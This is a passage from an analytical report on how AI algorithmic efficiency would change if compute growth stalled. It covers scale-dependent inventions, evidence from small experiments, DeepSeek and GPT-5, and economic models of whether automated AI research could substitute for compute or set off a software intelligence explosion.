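where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. It was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. Extended to the largest training runs of 2017, the year researchers introduced the Transformer, the formula gives about 77×.

The later changes to the Transformer had almost no such effect. The retro version's exponent was 0.089, and a difference that small would add less than a factor of two over six orders of magnitude. Switching between AdamW and plain gradient descent barely changed the exponent either.

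The team identified one other scale-dependent improvement, the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and data. They calculated the gain instead of measuring it, assuming that the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct and that developers had followed the older OpenAI rule, though nobody knows how closely they did. Their equation gives almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, 1.2× at 10^20, 3.4× at 10^22 and about 11× at 3×10^23, the size of GPT-3's training run.

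### Eleven years of progress, reconstructed

Combining these results, the team estimates that a modern Transformer at 2023 compute levels is 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7. Together they supply 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 0.88

Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6, including an assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts models. A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years averages 2.1× a year, compared with 2.5× for the original 22,000-fold estimate.

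The paper's first version, from 2025, gave larger totals of 6,930× by 2023 and 21,400× by 2025, which other writers still quote. Scale-dependent changes accounted for 89% and 91% of those totals, respectively. The revision roughly halved the 2023 total but hardly changed the scale-dependent share.

If most of the gain came from two inventions whose benefits grow with compute, then the measured rate of progress depends on what new models are compared with. The first version illustrates this with a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency seems to improve 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer of the same size. In this example, a developer whose compute had stopped growing would see no improvement.

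### What remains at a fixed scale

The first version of the study also allows a rough estimate of progress without growth in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares the 21,400-fold total with the gain of only 155-fold for training runs that stay at 10^18 FLOP. At that fixed scale, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. This assumes that the 155-fold gain took eight years, or 1.9× a year. Gundlach spreads the same gain over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.6× a year.

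Even those rates depend mostly on the switch to Transformers. After that switch, from 2019 to 2023, the study's estimated gain for small models is only 2.85×, or 1.3× a year. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible, implies 6.8× for the same four years. Gundlach suspects that some of the contestants' tricks don't work on larger models and that his own study missed some inventions.

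Neither figure includes better training data. A 2026 post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, reports an experiment that measured the effect of data too. The researchers took published training recipes and public text collections, one of each from successive years between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest raised efficiency 12-fold, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest raised it 3.7-fold.

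The post estimates the joint improvement at 1.57× a year, or 15× over six years. As in the experiments on Transformer components, the combined gain is well below the product of the separate gains, which here would be 44×. The post describes the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but that doesn't guarantee that their compute savings multiply.

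| Evidence from small models | What could improve | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first version, including the switch to Transformers | model design and training recipe | 1.6–1.9× |
| The same, 2019–2023 | model design and training recipe | 1.3× |
| NanoGPT speedrun, 2019–2026 | model design and training recipe | 1.6× |
| *pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2019–2025 | recipe and data | 1.57× |

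If compute stopped growing today, though, the largest runs would use more than 10^26 FLOP, not 10^18 or 10^19. Developers would keep all the savings that Transformers already give them at that scale. They could still invent methods that work only in very large runs, and would get the full benefit of each one at the scale they had reached. But they would lose the further increase in that benefit that comes with larger runs.

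Forethought describes each larger scale of compute as opening a new pool of possible improvements. Researchers have had little time to explore what works at the largest scale, so a stall might begin with many useful discoveries still to make. The small experiments could therefore understate what developers would achieve in the first years of a stall, though nobody knows how large the newest pool is.

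Gains from data are also uncertain at large scale. Most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same web crawl, so they largely reflect the one-time gain from better filtering. Small models may benefit more from strict filtering because they have limited capacity, while large ones need as much text as possible. Forethought cites a paper that found the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it's best not to filter at all.

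### How far the evidence reaches

The MIT team worked with very little compute. Its final experiments took three days on eight V100s, Nvidia chips from 2017, and its largest Transformer needed about 2×10^17 FLOP by the usual formula. The reconstruction extends the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in an exponent can change the result greatly. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, but the lines still pass through the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485× to 35,860×. Scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in every case the team tried.

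The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap. The team kept its LSTMs at one layer while its Transformers got deeper as they grew. Two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size the team tested, but a different depth might work best in a network thousands of times larger.

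Other errors could make the estimate of the scale-dependent share too low. The team treats mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought points to two studies, and in both studies the gain grows with compute. Their estimates of its size differ widely, with 7× at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20× at 10^20 FLOP in the other.

The largest gap in the evidence is post-training, which the study doesn't cover. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably works better in larger models. A model has to solve some problems by luck before training can reward its successes, and small models level off early. Nobody has measured how the savings from post-training change with compute, as the MIT team did for LSTMs and Transformers. A stall would hurt more than the table implies if post-training depends on scale as strongly as those results suggest pre-training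 does, but less if better practice problems help equally at every scale.

### Which inventions need more compute?

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had earlier divided inventions in a similar way. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if its main benefit appears only at high compute. They classified seven inventions, mostly from published results:

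| Invention | Compute-equivalent gain | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50× | dependent |
| Mixture of experts | 7–11× | dependent |
| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others | 4.8–7× | dependent |
| Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory needed to generate text | about 1×, but up to 12× faster generation | dependent |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.7× | independent |
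| Layer normalisation | 1.67× | independent |
| FlashAttention | 1×, but 2–4× faster in practice | independent |

All the largest gains are compute-dependent. Still, Sanderson and colleagues conclude that language models could keep improving even if the world's compute stopped growing. This inference is reasonable but weak. Almost every developer already uses rotary encoding, normalisation and FlashAttention or something similar, so those gains can't be made again. These techniques show that researchers can find improvements that don't need scale, but not how many are left.

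The team then trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights:

| Method | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

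The two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one, as the classification predicts. They may have helped the larger model more than that, because its final loss was lower with either method than without it. By the paper's definition, that should give a gain of at least 1×.

But the supposedly compute-independent methods lost much of their advantage when the model doubled in size. If that decline continued, they would be worth little in a large model. It probably levels off, since two model sizes and short training runs can't establish a trend, and rotary encoding remains standard in large models. Still, a gain measured in a small model may be a poor guide to the gain in a large one, even for methods that work at every scale.

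### Ideas need testing

Algorithmic progress also depends on compute because researchers need it to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion went to research and development (R&D). Only a minority of the R&D spending paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, other research and unreleased models. OpenAI therefore probably spent more on experiment compute than on the training compute that most statistics track.

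If compute stopped growing, a developer could still use billions of dollars' worth of it on experiments every year, but that amount would no longer increase. How much this would slow research depends on which kind of experiment matters. Suppose a developer tests ideas in runs that each use 1% as much compute as its largest model, and has enough compute for 100 tests a year. If all its compute grows fivefold, each test also becomes five times as large, so it can still run only 100. Growth in compute has never let developers run more tests of this kind, so a stall wouldn't reduce the number they can run.

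If small tests of a fixed size are good enough, the same growth in compute would have allowed 500 tests instead of 100. A stall would then end growth in an important research input, and the idea-production equation implies that efficiency gains would slow. So the more useful small experiments are, the more growth in experiment compute has probably contributed to research, and the more its end could slow research. But researchers who can learn from small experiments can also get more out of a fixed stock of chips.

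### Do small experiments predict large results?

Small experiments can predict some results at larger scale. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun developed improvements on models with 124 million weights, and these gave similar, though slightly smaller, gains in a model with 1.5 billion, according to Gundlach. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks probably won't scale.

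Predicting how one method scales is easier than choosing between two methods, because the one that works better at small scale may do worse at large scale. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, said many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small tests can also make researchers reject a good method, as would have happened with sparse attention if they had tested it only on the 50-million-weight model.

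The Chinchilla correction shows how much compute such mistakes can waste. A test at 10^19 FLOP would have shown almost nothing wrong with OpenAI's older rule, but by the MIT team's equation, following it at GPT-3's scale wasted about nine-tenths of the compute. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the original experiments.

Some inventions hardly work in small models. Epoch AI suggests that training on human feedback and training models to reason would both have been a waste of time with GPT-2. Researchers could have had the ideas years earlier, but they needed larger models to find out that the ideas were good.

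Forethought adds that growing compute makes it easier to recognise methods whose advantage grows with scale. If nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. At small scale, the same Transformer might have lost to a carefully tuned LSTM. If compute stopped growing, an undiscovered method's advantage would stop growing too, so finding it would take better judgement or more careful experiments.

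### Better models with less training compute

No leading developer's total compute has stayed flat for several years, which would be the clearest test of whether algorithms would keep improving. The nearest examples are a model that improved on its predecessor with less training compute and a developer that couldn't buy the best chips.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (February 2025). Yet GPT-5 was much better at mathematics and programming. This is good evidence that the best models can improve without larger training runs. Even if the compute estimates are somewhat off, the improvement clearly didn't require a large increase in training compute.

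But OpenAI was shifting compute to where it was more useful. Reinforcement learning had been a small part of training, so a developer could increase it many times without raising the total much. OpenAI reported using ten times as much training compute for o3, released in April 2025, as for o1, its first reasoning model. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training, further tenfold increases require more compute overall. GPT-5 also uses more compute than GPT-4.5 to answer difficult questions, which isn't included in training compute.

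OpenAI's data centre capacity, measured in gigawatts, also grew about 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, so researchers developing GPT-5 could probably run far more experiments than those who had worked on earlier models. GPT-5 may have been trained partly on larger models' outputs as well. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI trained o3 this way, using outputs from GPT-4.5. If OpenAI did the same for GPT-5, the model's low training compute excludes some of the compute needed to build it.

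The other example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. US export controls prevented it from buying Nvidia's best chips, and it trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Sanderson and colleagues report that training took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse. Llama's training took about 11 times as much compute, whether measured in chip-hours or FLOP. DeepSeek's methods included mixture of experts, a form of attention that needs less memory, and 8-bit arithmetic.

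The comparison behind the 11-fold saving makes progress look faster than it was. Meta had deliberately chosen a simple design that uses every weight for every token, so Llama 3.1 was easy to beat on efficiency. DeepSeek released V3 five months later and was mostly catching up with capabilities that other developers had already reached. Mixture of experts, one of V3's main sources of savings, is on Sanderson and colleagues' list of compute-dependent advances. A shortage of chips can push a developer to use such methods well, but the methods still need large training runs to be worthwhile.

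DeepSeek had limited compute, but the amount it used was still growing. Based on the published model sizes and amounts of data, V3 took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP to train, three times as much as DeepSeek-V2 seven months earlier. The 2.8 million chip-hours also exclude the experiments that led to the final design. DeepSeek's chief executive said at the time that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, so he evidently didn't think better algorithms had removed the need for more compute.

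## Could automated research make up for missing compute?

Present evidence suggests that automated research could make up for only part of the missing compute. If AI systems did most AI research, research effort could grow while the stock of chips stayed the same. But chips are also needed to run the automated researchers and the experiments that test their ideas. How far automation could offset a stall in compute growth depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments, and the main attempt to estimate this from AI companies' choices produced two opposite results.

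### More research on the same chips

Developers increase human research effort by hiring, but they could increase automated research effort through software alone. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which then find the next improvement sooner. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. If it were strong enough, algorithms would improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, a scenario known as a software intelligence explosion.

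Making up for missing compute would require less than an intelligence explosion. At the illustrative growth rates, if compute stopped growing completely, algorithms would have to improve 15× a year instead of 3×, or about 2.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

The main objection is that ideas still need testing, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

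### Can labour replace compute?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, the scarce input sets a limit. The usual formula assumes that σ is constant:

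R = [γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research effort, E is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or automated) and γ is the weight on compute. If σ is 1, the formula becomes R = E^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal, E stays at 1 and L rises from 1 to 100. With σ = 2, the exponent inside the brackets is ½, so R = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² ≈ 30. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so R = 1/(0.5 + 0.005) ≈ 1.98. In the second case, the labour term shrinks to 0.005 but the compute term stays at 0.5, so no amount of labour can raise R above 2.

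| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 100× labour | With 10,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30× | 2,550× | none |
| 1 | 10× | 100× | none |
| 0.91 | 7.7× | 36× | 1,024× |
| 0.83 | 6.0× | 15× | 32× |
| 0.71 | 3.9× | 5.3× | 5.7× |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |

Because ideas get harder to find, a ceiling on research effort produces a jump in progress and then a slowdown. A higher ceiling makes the jump bigger but hardly changes the growth in later years. Suppose that λ and β in the idea-production equation are both 1, efficiency is growing 3× a year, and unlimited automated researchers appear overnight. With σ at 0.71, efficiency would grow about 7× in the first year, 1.9× in the second and 1.5× in the third. With σ at 0.83, which raises the ceiling, it would grow about 36× in the first year, 2× in the second and 1.5× in the third.

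In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, r, the return to research, only has to exceed 1. If σ equals 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, each discovery would have to make the next one easier. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an intelligence explosion without any AI.

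### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. They compared each company's ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their research money on it. Companies would do this if compute can easily replace labour, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

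A second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each FLOP got cheaper. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on something whose price is rising probably can't do without it. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

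| Data used | σ, any compute (standard error) | σ, near-frontier experiments (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Since 2020 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The first version has better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out that adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changes the result, which shouldn't happen if that version were correct.

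Neither column is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the estimate comes from how headcount changed with relative prices. Many of the wages are guesses based on job advertisements and similar sources.

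The last row counts better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute, which lowers the first estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moves σ from above 1 to below it, though only by about one standard error. The same adjustment also weakens the objection about compute. If better algorithms make both experiments and researchers cheaper, both inputs grow on a fixed stock of chips, and the ceiling in the formula rises with them.

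### Changing the experiments

Tom Davidson made a similar point a few months earlier in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He was responding to Epoch AI, which had taken an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing. With equal weights, that elasticity caps research at about six times its present pace.

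Davidson finds such a low cap implausible. It would mean that an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers, given today's chips, could never make algorithms improve more than six times as fast. Such researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising runs early and optimise every piece of code, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. Estimates from manufacturing come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. They also measure the effect of having more workers rather than smarter ones.

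His more important argument is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative, and that these still need as much compute as before. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress should then have slowed already. Training runs grew faster than the world's compute stock, so the number of full-size runs the stock could support roughly halved every year, yet measured algorithmic progress continued.

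This reply is good but not conclusive. Staff numbers at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year in the same period, and part of the measured progress came from the larger runs themselves, so these other inputs may have hidden the effect of scarcer experiments. In a stall, the largest runs would also stop growing, so the number of near-frontier experiments would stop falling.

Davidson's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would hardly limit the early stages of an explosion. He gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. He bases his estimate of σ mainly on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour.

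### A feedback loop below its threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating σ. They ask how much more research a developer gets done when its models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The loop sustains itself if

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here u is the proportional increase in research effort from gaining one ECI point. The 6.5 comes from the relation between compute and capability, in which a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 ECI points. With r = 1, the threshold for u is 15%.

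To estimate u, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain, which over 16 points works out to 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they think u has been rising.

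This result depends on the uncertain rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve 10× a year instead of 3×, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so 9% would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. A twofold gain would make u about 4%, which is below the threshold at either rate of progress.

AI might also speed up only some kinds of research. AI systems are best at problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster, and they could speed up that work without becoming much better at anything else.

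### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence on automated research comes from the companies that build the AI. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these companies' figures. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic also sorted its model research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of this work that Claude "leads" at 26%.

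| Figure | Who reports it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff about 4× as productive with Claude | Anthropic, self-reported | opinion, very likely too high |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day up about 8× from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, self-reported | more code isn't the same as more progress |
| Claude beat people at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for models from 2025 | Anthropic, self-reported | covers one part of research |
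| Claude "leads" 26% of model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, self-reported | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| Share of research compute that runs internal coding AI up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, self-reported in July 2026 | measures spending, not results |
| Technical workers 1.4–2× as productive with AI | survey by METR, self-reported by workers | not specific to AI research |

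All of these point the same way, but none measures how much faster algorithms improve. The share that grew 100-fold must also have started at 1% or less, because a share can't exceed 100%.

Results on real research problems are just as hard to interpret. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, notes that AI has contributed to hard optimisation problems, including the NanoGPT speedrun. It adds that these contributions are difficult to compare with human effort and that people mostly report successes. One reported success is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found improvements that cut the time to train a language model by 1%. In their developers' own tests, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they usually fail at complex debugging.

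Developers could directly measure how well research labour substitutes for compute by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but admit that it would be expensive. Using AI labour instead of extra staff would make it cheaper.

### More researchers, the same ideas

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why doubling the resources for research might not double its output. A factory with twice the workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice. But two research teams may do the same work, and the second copy of an idea is nearly worthless.

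The exponent λ in the idea-production equation represents this loss. In the example with σ = 2, 100 times the labour raises research effort 30-fold. If λ is 0.5, that makes progress only 5.5 times as fast. Copies of one model may duplicate one another's work more than people do, because they tend to produce the same ideas, but they could also share results faster.

Some research also has to happen in sequence. An experiment may depend on the result of the previous one, and a training run consists of steps that each build on the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies two major obstacles, the months needed to train each new generation of AI and the limited number of experiments that can run in parallel on fixed compute. It concludes that workarounds for both are plausible.

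### Automated researchers need chips too

A developer's chips limit how many automated researchers it can run. Suppose it has enough inference compute for 10,000. If inference becomes 3× as efficient in a year, the same chips can run 30,000. If its compute also grew 2.3×, it could run 69,000. If compute stalls, it can run only 30,000, and the chips running them are unavailable for experiments.

Efficiency gains may not increase the number of automated researchers either. Genewein and colleagues point out that more advanced AI might need much more compute for each task. A developer would then have better researchers but not necessarily more of them.

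Tadepalli makes the number of automated researchers central to his model. Progress in AI can let it perform a larger share of research tasks and do more research per unit of compute on the tasks it already performs. An explosion needs both. If AI only took on more tasks, the developer would have to spread the same compute over more work. Greater efficiency alone would leave progress limited by the work that only people can do.

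He compares each rate of improvement with the growth of research inputs, and a ratio above 1 is enough for that half of the condition. The ratio is 3.45 for the share of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so it covers only some of the effects of a stall in compute growth.

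A stall in compute growth would also slow automation. Since 2023, the length of tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 131 days, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. If training compute stopped growing and software kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would be about nine months instead of four.

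Automated researchers might also discover methods that developers can't yet use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute. In that model, research could produce many better algorithms while compute growth stalled, but capability would stop rising until developers had enough compute to use them.

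If compute growth stalled soon, the elasticity of substitution (σ) would matter less than the debate suggests. Suppose automation made research labour four times as productive while experiment compute stayed fixed. With equal weights, research effort would rise 1.6-fold if σ is 0.5 and 2.25-fold if σ is 2. Even if λ is 1, both fall short of the 2.5-fold increase needed to replace the growth in training compute, and effort would have to keep growing as ideas got harder to find. With 100 times the labour, effort would rise 2-fold if σ is 0.5 and 30-fold if σ is 2. Automated research could therefore soften an early stall under almost any assumption, but it could replace compute growth only if developers had automated far more of their research and could learn enough from cheaper or smaller experiments.

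## How would the combined rate of progress change?

Progress would slow a little if chips stopped improving and a lot if spending stopped growing. On illustrative figures, effective compute now grows 15× a year. It would still grow 8.5× to 10.7× a year without better chips, but only 1.8× to 4.2× without growth in spending. The lower figure in each range assumes that algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does, and the higher one assumes that it doesn't. Most of the disagreement among forecasters is about which assumption is right.

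### Chips, spending or both

Suppose that training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×. Better chips account for a factor of 1.4 in the compute growth, which is between their long-run improvement of about 1.3× a year and the recent 1.49×. Larger budgets and longer training runs account for the remaining factor of about 3.6.

| What stops | Training compute | Effective compute if efficiency still grows 3× | Efficiency growth needed to keep 15× | Effective compute if efficiency slows with compute |
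|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5× | 15× | 3× | 15× |
| Chip improvement | 3.6× | 10.7× | 4.2× | 8.5× |
| Spending growth | 1.4× | 4.2× | 10.7× | 1.8× |
| Both | 1× | 3× | 15× | 1× |

In the last column, the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency falls by the same proportion as that of compute. Without better chips, compute growth drops to log 3.57 / log 5 = 79% of its old rate. Efficiency then grows 3^0.79 = 2.4× a year, so combined progress is 3.57 × 2.4 = 8.5× a year.

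If algorithmic efficiency kept growing 3× a year, progress that now takes one year would take 14 months without better chips, 23 months without spending growth and 30 months without either. If efficiency growth slowed along with compute growth, the same progress would take 15 months without better chips and almost five years without spending growth, and progress would stop without either.

The end of chip improvement has a limited effect in both columns because better chips account for only about a fifth of compute growth on a logarithmic scale. To offset it, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 1.3 times as fast as before, also in logarithms. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty in present estimates, and automated research might achieve it. Offsetting flat budgets would take 2.2 times the present rate, which researchers would have to sustain as ideas got harder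 to find.

These results don't depend heavily on the starting figure of 5×. Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4× a year across AI models since 2010, which would lower the total from 15× to 13×. But if efficiency doesn't depend on compute, the figures of 4.2× and 3× for flat budgets stay the same, because they include no spending growth.

Those two figures also assume that training runs stop getting longer and that utilisation stops rising. Utilisation hardly matters, since Epoch AI puts its share of past growth at about 7%. But if runs kept lengthening 1.4× a year, effective compute with flat budgets would grow 5.9× a year instead of 4.2×, until developers reached the longest run worth doing.

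If a company's annual chip purchases stopped growing, its progress would also slow gradually, because it would still be adding to its stock of chips. If chips kept improving at the recent rate of 1.49× a year, training kept its share of the stock and algorithmic efficiency grew 3× a year, effective compute would grow 5.7× in the first year, 5.1× in the second and 4.8× in the third.

The two assumptions about efficiency are extremes, and the truth is probably somewhere between them. Suppose the 88% of past gains that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes to scale-dependent inventions depended entirely on compute growth, and the other 12% didn't depend on it at all. Effective compute would then grow 8.8× a year without better chips, 2.0× without spending growth and 1.1× without either. These rates are close to those in the pessimistic column. But the study leaves out post-training,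 and part of the benefit of those inventions came from discovering them rather than from scaling them up.

Genewein and colleagues use similar inputs. They multiply annual gains of 1.5× from chips, 2.5× from spending and 3× from algorithms to get 11.25×, which they round down to 10×. If spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of a fixed AI workload to keep falling by a factor of at least four each year. At that minimum rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

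That forecast is about existing abilities getting cheaper, so it can hold even if the best models hardly improve. Most of the saving still depends on better algorithms. If efficiency growth slowed in proportion to compute, as in the last column of the table, the cost would fall by a factor of only 1.8 a year, and the same job would cost about $30 million after six years.

### When ideas get harder to find

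In the standard model of research, efficiency growth would slow gradually after compute stopped growing, rather than drop immediately to a new steady rate. How gradually depends on β, the exponent that describes how much harder new ideas are to find as efficiency rises. Suppose that research input, including staff and experiment compute, stays fixed from now on.

1. The proportional growth rate of efficiency is g = k × A^(−β), where A is efficiency and k is a constant because research is constant.
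2. When A grows at rate g, A^(−β) shrinks at rate βg. The growth rate therefore falls according to dg/dt = −βg².
3. Starting from an initial rate g₀, the solution is g(t) = g₀ / (1 + βg₀t).
4. Adding up the growth over t years gives a total gain of (1 + βg₀t)^(1/β).

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency has lately grown about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9× to 37×. They calculated how much growth in effective compute would explain the rise in time horizons (the length of the tasks that models can complete), then subtracted the growth in training compute. A rate of 3.5× a year gives g₀ = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25. With β = 1, the gain over five years is 1 + 1.25 × 5, or about 7×. The values of β below are illustrative, because nobody has measured it for AI research as a whole.

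| β | Gain over five years | Growth in the fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the old trend) | 525× | 3.5× |
| 0.3 | 34× | 1.6× |
| 0.5 | 17× | 1.4× |
| 1 | 7× | 1.2× |

Most of the slowdown comes early. With β = 1, the growth rate halves in less than ten months, and with β = 0.3, it halves in 2.7 years. The next halving takes twice as long in each case. The estimate of β for the chess program Stockfish is 0.48, near the middle of the table, but chess programs may be a poor guide to language models.

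If training compute also stood still, these gains of 7× to 34× would be the only growth in effective compute. Under the old trend, with compute growing 5× a year and efficiency 3.5×, effective compute would have grown about 1.6 million times in five years. At that rate, a gain of 7× to 34× takes 8 to 15 months.

Steady growth in the past is evidence only of the return to research, λ/β, not of β itself. A field with λ and β both equal to 1 and a field with both equal to 0.3 have the same return, so they would have improved equally fast in the past. In the five years after a halt, the second would gain nearly five times as much as the first.

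### A model that ties time horizons to compute

Whitfill and colleagues apply the same research equation to time horizons, on the assumption that experiment compute is the only scarce input to algorithmic research. Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute and E experiment compute. The horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, so

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. If E has grown steadily for long enough, efficiency grows in proportion to it:

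growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's total research compute. Both then grow at the same rate, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a fairly constant rate. If both rates were constant, γ must have been too. So if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of time horizons also halves.

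OpenAI doesn't publish its research compute, so Whitfill and colleagues estimated it from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To convert dollars to FLOP, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what the chips cost and how heavily it used them.

The team compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to check whether γ is constant. Models in one family share nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in training compute. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families.

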